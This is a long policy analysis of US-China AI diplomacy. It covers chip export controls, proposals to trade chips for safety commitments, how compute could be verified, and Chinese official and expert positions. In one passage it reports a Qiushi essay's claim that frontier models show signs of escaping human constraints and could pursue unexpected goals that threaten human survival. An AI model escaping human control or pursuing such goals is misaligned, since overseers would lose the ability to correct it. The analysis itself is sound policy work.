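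It is also hard to say how large a lead would be enough. If Schneider's figures are right, China was 18 months behind at the end of 2022, which is the lower end of McGuire's target. It did not give up, and then closed most of the gap. McGuire could fairly reply that AI improves faster now, so an 18-month lead means much more than it did then, and that few leaders in 2022 thought AI would decide the balance of power. But neither he nor Anthropic says how Washington could tell that Beijing had lost hope, so supporters can blame any failure of the policy on too little pressure.

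Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favour pressure but expect China to reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They would threaten throttling to win a deal that slows both countries. This gives Beijing a clearer reason to sign than McGuire's plan does, because signing would spare it the throttling, whereas McGuire would keep the controls either way.

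### Would the United States limit itself?

A country with a two-year lead needs an agreement less than a country with an eight-month lead does. It also has more to lose, because any limit on its best models gives the other side time to catch up. In his September article, McGuire finds no case in which the stronger side gave up its overall advantage in a critical technology by treaty. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan refused to confine his missile defence programme to the laboratory, even when Gorbachev offered deep nuclear cuts in return.

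Some Americans already oppose negotiated limits on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues against them, and Trump has dismissed fears that AI poses an existential threat. People who think this way when the US lead is under a year would be unlikely to favor limits more if it doubled.

McGuire's own history suggests one kind of limit that a country in the lead might accept. In 1972 the United States agreed to cap missile defences although it had the better technology. It had concluded that this advantage was of little use, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm any system by building more missiles, which were comparatively cheap. A lead in models that nobody can reliably control might be no more useful, and American leaders could then agree to restrict those models without feeling they had lost anything.

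The companies now provide some evidence for this. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported a slowdown too. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These are companies, not governments, and six weeks is a short time. But they acted out of fear of their own models, without any Chinese concession.

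A large lead would leave room for such delays. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months on testing and still be well in front. Domino Theory reports that McGuire made a similar point to Politico, saying that a lead would let Washington write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. This may be the strongest reason to want a lead, and it holds even if China never signs anything. But using the lead for delays would work against his larger plan, because each month that American developers wait narrows the gap and gives Beijing more reason to think it can catch up.

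### Would China comply, or cut corners?

McGuire expects China to keep an agreement out of fear that the United States would detect violations and punish them. That fear depends on verification, which he thinks is impossible at present. And if American models are good enough to expose Chinese cheating but Chinese models are too weak to expose American cheating, Beijing would have to trust Washington to keep its promises. The INF Treaty dealt with this problem by letting each side conduct intrusive inspections of the other.

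Without an agreement, a country that is far behind might take more risks to catch up. Chinese developers already publish less about safety than American ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, and it treats this as a reason to keep China behind. But these companies were already behind when they skipped the tests or kept the results to themselves, so the same figure could support the opposite conclusion. Lack of money, weak customer demand and different regulations might also explain the lack of published results.

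If tighter controls pushed Chinese companies further behind, they might go back to releasing all their models with open weights, which Anthropic itself lists among the dangers of Chinese AI. Schneider says these companies first gave their models away because the models were not good enough to sell. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private, as one would expect if the models are becoming good enough to sell.

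A wider lead would still reduce the harm by giving defenders time to prepare. They would have two years, for example, if Chinese open models reached a dangerous level two years after American ones. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A delay would therefore help against cyberattacks even if Chinese companies became more careless. It would help less against biological weapons, because protecting people from them takes longer than fixing software.

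Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he quotes a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, when developers do not know how capable their rivals are, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but safer at higher levels. This is a useful warning against assuming that less competition always means more safety. But the result concerns the number of competitors, not the gap between the top two, so it does not refute Anthropic's argument. Ding says only that researchers should look at the assumption more closely.

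### What pressure does to the talks

Both McGuire and Anthropic want to press China and talk to it at the same time. Triolo, the industry analyst, objects that Anthropic never explains how safety talks would survive what he calls "sharper competitive denial". In a post that Domino Theory quotes, he argues that it will be harder to discuss safety with China while publicly attributing its progress to loopholes, theft and authoritarian ambition. Ding makes the same complaint about chip controls. He adds that if chips can one day report how their owners use them, they could help check an agreement, and the controls could remove that option. He allows that the controls might still be worth it.

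Defenders of the controls can answer that China has lived with them since 2022, so the diplomatic damage is done and lifting them now would not restore trust. This is a fair defence of the existing controls but a weaker one of McGuire's plan, which would add new ones. Triolo objects partly to the public accusations, and Washington could close loopholes without calling Chinese researchers thieves. But McGuire thinks China is stealing American technology and might not want to stay quiet about it.

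In the summer, Triolo warned that if Washington punished Chinese AI companies, China's retaliation could wreck both the AI dialogue and the September summit, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Both went ahead, but his warning depended on how many companies Washington targeted and how severely, so this does not show that the talks could withstand maximum pressure.

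The response to Amodei's September essay fits Triolo's argument better. Amodei proposed that American companies slow down, which one might have expected China to welcome. But he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The proposed restrictions probably made it easier for Chinese officials to ignore the proposed slowdown, although the dialogue still went ahead.

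Ding's broader criticism is about timing. Anthropic thinks the next two years will be decisive, but Ding replies that in 2025 Amodei gave an earlier date for the same event. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that armies and economies took decades to absorb them. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a year or two matters less and the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more, especially the risk that they help China build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls and still cannot make enough good ones.

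Events since May have weakened Ding's argument about speed, at least for some dangers. An agent can break into another company's systems before an economy has reorganised around AI. His argument holds up better for economic and military power, which depend on how well large organisations use AI.

### Changes since the autumn summits

McGuire's September article appeared on the day Trump and Xi met in Washington, two days before the governments announced the incident channel. He had become a little less certain about the US lead, which he now put at six months to a year. He gave more weight to warnings that humans could lose control of advanced models, and wrote that the two countries would eventually have to negotiate an agreement on AI development. But he called such an agreement "exceedingly unlikely" under current conditions, and still argued that Washington must first convince China that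 it cannot catch up.

In May McGuire wrote that nuclear weapons were probably the only military area in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. The understanding on military AI from the Shenzhen summit in November is weak evidence against his claim until the two governments explain what it requires. An army can keep a person in the process and still use AI for nearly everything else.

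Anthropic's position has changed more. In May the company presented a secure American lead as the way to make AI development safer. By September Amodei thought that the leading developers also had to slow down. He has not softened on China. Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that he told CBS News he held "a hawkish position". The two views are consistent, because a company that wants American developers to slow down has even more reason to stop Chinese ones from catching up in the meantime.

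The US government has allowed limited H200 sales while tightening other controls, which falls short of maximum pressure. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path could leave China resentful of the controls and still hoping to catch up, and McGuire expects no agreement under those conditions.

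## The case for one bargain covering chips and safety

In a limited safety dialogue, the US cannot easily ask China to stop publishing its best models, because China would be giving up a successful commercial strategy. McGuire would wait until pressure had changed minds in Beijing. Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the chip controls in exchange.

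Mallaby is a financial journalist who wrote a book about Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. He supported the controls in the Washington Post in January 2023. In 2026 he argued in the New York Times that they had failed, and in May he explained why he had changed his mind in an interview with The Wire China. On an eight-day book tour of China, he had about thirty conversations about AI, and people kept raising safety unprompted. This surprised him because friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect that nobody there cared. He admits that his evidence is limited. His translator warned him that some of the elite were discussing safety, but that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration.

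### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Mallaby separates two dangers. One is that China will use powerful AI against the United States, which he would handle through deterrence and perhaps some limits on the arms race. The other, which he thinks is more likely, is that criminals and terrorists will get hold of it. His model for the second danger is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow both supported despite their rivalry. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear power if they did not build a bomb.

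His version for AI has four parts:

1. The United States and China agree on common safety standards.
2. Each government reviews models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.
3. Neither country allows developers to release powerful models with open weights.
4. Other countries can have AI on the same terms. He thinks they would have to accept, because none of them can build advanced AI independently.

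Mallaby singles out open weights because developers cannot recall them. By contrast, he says Anthropic and OpenAI shut out hackers who had used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico. He expects Beijing to restrict a Chinese equivalent of Mythos at home for its own reasons. But Beijing might still let companies release an open version abroad, where it would mainly disrupt Western networks, and parallel precautions would not prevent that.

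Mallaby calls looser chip controls a "sweetener". He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain in force. But he thinks easing or removing them would be "a trade worth considering" if it secured the agreement, because China is only about six months behind even with them.

### Would China need a payment?

Mallaby and McGuire debated the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. McGuire agreed that no government wants a freely available model that can design biological weapons. He concluded that China should join an agreement to prevent this without receiving American chips in return.

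The nuclear precedent partly supports Mallaby. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rewarded countries that gave up the bomb, but in his plan China would be one of the two sponsors, as the Soviet Union was. Washington did not give Moscow nuclear technology in return for its support.

Mallaby's best reply is that he wants China to do more than it would out of self-interest. Abandoning open models would be a "big regime shift" for Chinese companies, and easing the controls would remove one of their reasons for releasing such models. He also thinks China sees the controls as an act of aggression, which makes cooperation harder. In the podcast he said Washington had to choose in 2022 between depriving China of chips and seeking its help against proliferation. McGuire replied that Biden officials had considered seeking China's help but rejected the idea because they thought managing AI jointly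 with China was much riskier than having a large lead, and because they did not expect China to act in good faith.

The two men also disagree about what the United States would be giving up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* supports Mallaby. It puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even as controls tightened. On the other side, the think tank CNAS (2025) cites DeepSeek's founder, who called the controls his company's biggest constraint. Both could be right if the chip shortage mainly hurts China's AI business. Washington could then offer China something valuable while giving up fairly little, and Mallaby's trade would make sense.

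McGuire thinks the United States would soon have more to lose from such a bargain. He said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If so, the United States would be giving up its advantage just before it became decisive.

### What Washington has sold, and for what

The United States has already bargained with AI chips, but over trade rather than safety. In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20, an Nvidia chip weaker than the H200. Twelve Democratic senators complained in a letter (Office of Senator Cortez Masto, 2025) that cabinet members had called the reversal a "negotiating chip" to get China to lift its restrictions on rare earths.

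After meeting Xi in late 2025, and after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials judge each license application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it.

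The conditions on chip exports to China protect American supply and security. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026), shipments to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, buyers must prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says the testing must take place in the United States, and that Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of such chips at the same time. The US government therefore collects duty on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

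None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models Chinese companies train on the chips. The US trade representative said after the Beijing summit that the two sides had not discussed chip controls (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). There is no sign that China made a safety promise in return for the H200.

Few of the chips reached mainland China, and Beijing was the main obstacle. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the first deliveries arrived only in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would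 not approve large imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and had then stopped shipping them, but she did not give a reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

The mainland probably has tens of thousands of H200s, though the exact number is unclear. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 65,000 chips, or somewhat more because the server price includes other expensive parts. The stockpile in Hong Kong would have cost several times as much, so one quarter's licensed sales cannot account for most of it.

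Chinese companies clearly want more Nvidia chips. The price of an H200 server tripled in a year, and AsiaOne reports that three of them ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that the controls allow. But Washington would be bargaining with the Chinese government, which keeps out most of the H200s that US rules already allow Chinese companies to buy, so Beijing is unlikely to give up open models for more of them. Newer chips or chipmaking equipment might tempt it more, but those concessions would also worry American critics most.

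### A concession Washington could not take back

Singer and Sheehan, both Carnegie scholars, want to keep chips out of any safety bargain. One problem with including them is that China could abandon its side of the deal at any time and keep using the chips it had already received. Washington could then stop further sales, but McGuire warns that this might take a few years to have much effect.

Selling the chips in stages would limit the damage if China broke the agreement. The United States could license a fixed number each quarter and stop after a violation, and case-by-case licensing already gives officials most of the power they would need. Older chips also lose value as better ones appear. But China could receive several batches before one of its companies released a dangerous open model, and neither the chips nor the model could be taken back.

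Washington could instead let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres outside China. McGuire regards such access as a loophole, but he acknowledged in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the United States could switch it off. Mallaby doubted this would work if American companies did not know which of their customers were Chinese. A formal agreement could address this by requiring the customers to identify themselves.

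The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres moved in the other direction by requiring licences for chips in centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Washington could still offer these licences as its concession in a future agreement. But Beijing already worries about relying on American chips it owns, and would probably worry more about chips Washington could turn off.

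### What an inspector could count

In May 2026 the free-market R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advised the administration to talk but not to sign anything. R Street supports discussing shared concerns and setting up crisis channels. It opposes binding limits, arguing that they give an advantage to whoever cheats by holding back whoever complies.

R Street bases this on two precedents. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a vast secret weapons programme. R Street expects AI to be at least as hard to control, because it has no equivalent of tonnage and a laboratory that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

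Japan left openly, however, and inspectors could not have prevented that. The Soviet programme is a better warning about AI, although the bioweapons treaty, unlike the INF Treaty, had no system of inspections.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could count computing power. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which is concerned with threats to human survival. They assume an agreement to supervise every group of AI chips whose computing power exceeds a set threshold. Inspectors would then have three jobs.

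The first is to track new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data centre.

They would also have to watch those data centres with cameras and measure their power use and network traffic. To check that a company had described a training run honestly, they could repeat part of it and compare the results. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut. Some of this needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as highly feasible within two years, because ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough.

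Finding hidden data centres is the hardest job. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites can find the larger sites by their cooling equipment. The table gives site sizes in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which is about as fast as the H200 but has less memory.

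| Chips at the site | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Deliberately hidden sites are harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Several Chinese companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, enough for a site near the smallest size that satellite searches reliably detect.

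How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By a rough calculation, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ in about a month but need eight years to reach 10²⁷. Inspectors would therefore have a fair chance of enforcing the loosest limit but little chance of enforcing the tightest. A secret site with 100,000 chips could reach the loosest limit in under ten months, though it would be much harder to hide.

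The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, and inspectors cannot count algorithms. Inspectors would have just as much trouble determining the purpose of a training run. Repeating part of the run can confirm which calculations a company performed, but the same training that helps a model repair software can help it attack software. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated the nuclear analogy with Mallaby, similarly argues that a bomb is easy to tell from a civilian reactor, while harmful and harmless uses of AI are much harder to separate in a treaty.

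Koopmanschap and Barten answer R Street's claim that there is nothing to measure, but they do not show that a US-China treaty would work. They do not explain how each country would check the other's enforcement, what would happen after a violation, or whether either would admit foreign inspectors. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC's records.

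Their plan depends partly on export controls that would stop countries outside the agreement from buying chips or chipmaking equipment. A chips-for-safety deal could fit with this if China received American chips only for registered data centres. Inspectors would then know where each of those chips was, whereas they often do not know where smuggled chips are.

Mallaby's ban on open weights would need much less inspection than a limit on training, because everyone would know if a Chinese company published a powerful model. Officials would still have to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish, and they would discover a violation only after people had started downloading the model. The United States also couldn't easily tell whether China was reviewing models seriously before release.

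### Wright's case for wider engagement

The writer Robert Wright doubts that agreements on particular dangers, which he calls "surgical collaboration", will be enough. In NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* (July 2026), he expects safety to require increasingly detailed coordination between the two governments, supported by deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. These ties would create what he calls "organic transparency", the informal knowledge each country gains of the other through ordinary contact, which would supplement official checks.

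Wright does not propose a sale of chips there. But the engagement he wants would be difficult to combine with broad technology denial, so his argument supports negotiating over more of the relationship. He also addresses a gap in verification, since visiting researchers might learn things about a laboratory's methods that no satellite could show. But companies most want to protect those methods, and many American officials would see the visits as opportunities for theft. The two countries' 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft did not last, even though they had extensive trade and academic ties at the time.

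Even some people hostile to China now take a treaty seriously. Wright cites Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, who wants the US government to have time to test dangerous models without letting China race ahead. Harris thinks this would require either an enforceable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning efforts to disrupt China's AI industry that stop short of open war. He calls verifying a treaty "very hard". Wright is more optimistic and thinks the present dialogue, which he understood to be mostly about cybersecurity, could grow naturally if the two governments avoid a crisis.

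### Whether Congress would allow it

A deal on chips would face strong opposition in Congress. In an October 2025 letter, twelve Democratic senators told Trump that export controls "must not be on the negotiating table". They were writing about trade talks and did not mention AI safety, so some might judge a safety agreement differently. But they also accused him of giving up security tools for "empty promises", and a Chinese safety commitment that nobody could verify would invite the same complaint.

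Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Even before then, Morrison Foerster noted predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of how the administration handles the diversion of chips to China.

Congress could make a deal politically damaging, but would have more trouble stopping it. Trump opened H200 sales through a Commerce Department rule, without new legislation. A law to reverse such a rule would need his signature or two-thirds of both houses. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so the administration would probably choose a less formal agreement. The next president could then cancel the licences, so Beijing would have to decide whether to give up open models in exchange for chip access that might end with Trump's term in January 2029.

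## China's position and the argument over multilateral venues

The American strategies all depend on what China wants from the talks. Sheehan expects China to take precautions for its own security, McGuire thinks it mainly wants technology, and Mallaby would offer it chips in exchange for giving up open models. The Chinese government has published little that would show what it wants. As Xiao wrote in September, Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical discussion but has never set out a public agenda for the new dialogue. Many of the proposed topics have therefore come from Americans.

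### What the government says

China's official statements on AI are short and repetitive. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He wanted the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". In Shenzhen in November, he asked for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

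Neither text defines human control. The term could mean that an officer approves each strike, that a developer can shut a system down, or that the state can supervise the companies.

Chinese officials also insist on equality, though usually for the relationship as a whole. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In May the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called "equal-footed consultation" the only right way to handle economic disputes. His comment appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), which covers the Beijing summit at length without mentioning AI. For AI, equality would presumably rule out any test or limit that applied to Chinese companies but not to American ones.

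The demand on chips comes from ministries, in response to particular American measures. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, which requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it did not (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry, in these reports, made the AI dialogue conditional on repeal of the rule, and two days later Xi called for cooperation on safety. In public, at least,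 China is asking for both a change in US chip policy and cooperation on safety, without offering one in return for the other.

But China does not seem to insist on a separate track. Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks, also led the Chinese side when the two trade teams discussed AI in September, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

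The two governments' accounts of each other are less reliable than their accounts of themselves. Hours before the September meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Chinese record says Trump told Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had not published its own record by the next morning. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

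### What Chinese experts propose

Chinese scholars have been much more specific. The best-known proposals come from Tsinghua University in Beijing and Fudan University in Shanghai. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected several of them in May and cautions that such views help shape the debate in China but are not government policy.

Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic and wants work on narrow issues where both countries clearly share a risk. In September she sorted these issues using the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks:

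- **Misuse by non-state actors.** She would start here. The governments could agree on kinds of critical infrastructure to protect, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities.
- **Malfunctions.** A joint technical working group would meet regularly to compare test methods, incident reports and release practices.
- **Systemic risks.** These include harm to children and the loss of jobs. Xiao thinks they may be the least sensitive politically, and so the easiest place to show goodwill.

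She worries about malfunctions partly because if an AI system sent a false warning or accidentally broke into a foreign network, the other country could mistake it for an attack and retaliate. She therefore proposed emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which might later grow into a formal crisis line. Three weeks after her article appeared, the two governments agreed on the incident channel.

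The usefulness of a contact point depends on who answers it. Xiao points out that most people who understand frontier models work for companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. Chinese and American researchers also now have fewer chances to meet, and some worry that attending a technical discussion could make it harder to travel later. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

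Sun Chenghao, who works at the same centre, wants to build on the 2024 statement that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He would widen it to include Britain, France, Russia and eventually the United Nations (UN), and add detailed methods for assessing risks and agreed red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, where he considers a total ban unrealistic. The Shenzhen understanding that AsiaOne reported extends the principle from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, but it has none of the operational detail Sun wants. Adding countries and adding detail may also conflict. Five nuclear powers could probably sign a general sentence about human control, but they would find it much harder to tell one another where they use software in their warning systems.

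Cai, the deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan, sets three conditions for cooperation:

- **Reciprocity.** Each side would share incident reports, test methods, red-team experience and ways of detecting deepfakes. China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".
- **Bounded scope.** The talks would keep to high-risk problems, in which she includes AI-enabled fraud.
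- **Openness.** A few technological powers could not run AI governance as a closed club without developing countries.

Bessent gave grounds for her worry about one-sided rules in May, when he said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants at Cai's centre, quotes him and argues that the terms for the H200 pose a similar problem. Sending the chips through the United States for testing has raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and accepting the arrangement could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

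The research assistants go further than Xiao, Sun or Cai in linking chips to safety. They call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. But they expect gradual consultations on particular chip issues rather than one comprehensive bargain.

### Does China want safety for its own sake?

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan [青原], 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the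 strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The rest of the essay gives some support to the cautious reading. Qing Yuan gives the threat to human survival one sentence, and also discusses faked recordings of politicians, AI-run attacks on city water and power systems, the poverty of developing countries in AI, and the harm done by export controls. The remedies include red lines and emergency systems, but Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government whose main fear was losing control of frontier models would probably not start there. But a Party journal can complain about export controls without mentioning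 human extinction, as Chinese ministries regularly do, so the warning is hard to explain as a bargaining tactic alone.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab was testing models for extreme risks in 2025, before the official dialogue resumed. In September 2026 China published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which covers loss of control and malicious use. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the framework in an interview with The Paper, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), though he thought China still had to develop its system further.

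Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July to safety, as Xiao notes, and urged countries to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The conference chair's statement, published by Xinhua as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), repeats the list and asks leading AI companies to fit their models with the necessary guardrails. These appeals point towards legislation, but they do not specify which models a law would cover or what a developer would have to prove before releasing one.

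Interest in AI risk also extends beyond the government. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Most summarised the essays' warnings seriously, although they often left out criticism of the Communist Party, and only 43 percent mentioned US-China competition. State-affiliated outlets played a small part, and the author found no coherent state-led line on the subject. If safety were mainly a diplomatic talking point, the state would probably promote it more. But 85 percent of the articles took no position on what they summarised, and people who read AI news do not decide what China offers in negotiations.

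The behaviour of Chinese companies is the best argument on the other side. By Thorbecke's September count, only five of ten leading developers had reported safety evaluations with any release in the past year. That looks better than Anthropic's earlier figure, but the two counts cover different groups of companies and may not measure the same thing. Some companies are also openly pursuing what *Qiushi* warns about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Neither company seems to expect the government to stop it. But American developers have similar ambitions, and nobody takes this as proof that Washington's interest in safety is a pretence.

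McGuire's suspicion that China uses safety talks to get technology rests mainly on how its diplomats behaved in Geneva. If Beijing were talking about safety to get chips, it might have been expected to accept the H200 chips on offer, but it has kept most of them out. This counts against the simplest version of McGuire's theory, though China could still want better chips or the machines to make its own. The protests over remote access also show that Beijing wants its companies to keep using American chips abroad.

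China's motives are probably mixed. The Communist Party places a high value on control, which gives it its own reasons to fear a model that nobody controls and also leads its testers to check whether models follow the official line. American negotiators may find it more useful to ask which precautions China would take without concessions in return than to ask about its motives. China already tests models and writes safety frameworks, and it has agreed to exchange information about incidents. There is no comparable sign that it would give up powerful open models.

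### Which forum?

AI can harm people in countries that have no part in the US-China talks, a problem that Cai's third condition raises and the American proposals mostly do not address. There are at least four alternatives to a purely bilateral forum.

| Forum | China's position | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | One of two equal parties | Speed, with only two governments to satisfy | Other countries have no say |
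| United Nations | Member with wide support among developing countries | Legitimacy | Slow, and Washington opposes global controls |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founder and host | Help and a voice for poorer countries | Washington may see it as a Chinese project |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Outside it | Technical work among friendly governments | No direct access to Chinese developers |
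| US-led coalition | Outside it, and often its target | Few vetoes, and control of key technology | Cannot bind China |

China officially prefers that the UN have the central role. The Shanghai chair's statement supports two new UN bodies, a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, and calls for all countries to have equal rights in making the rules. The case for this is strongest where poor countries face risks they did not create. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Miailhe told The Paper that African countries still building power grids and internet connections already feel forced to join the race.

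Even the UN's supporters agree that it is slow. Qing Yuan writes that countries often take years to negotiate a single technical standard, and that the UN struggles to coordinate the many other bodies at work on AI. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel only four months after agreeing on a dialogue. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a promise to open a channel is much easier to write than a standard.

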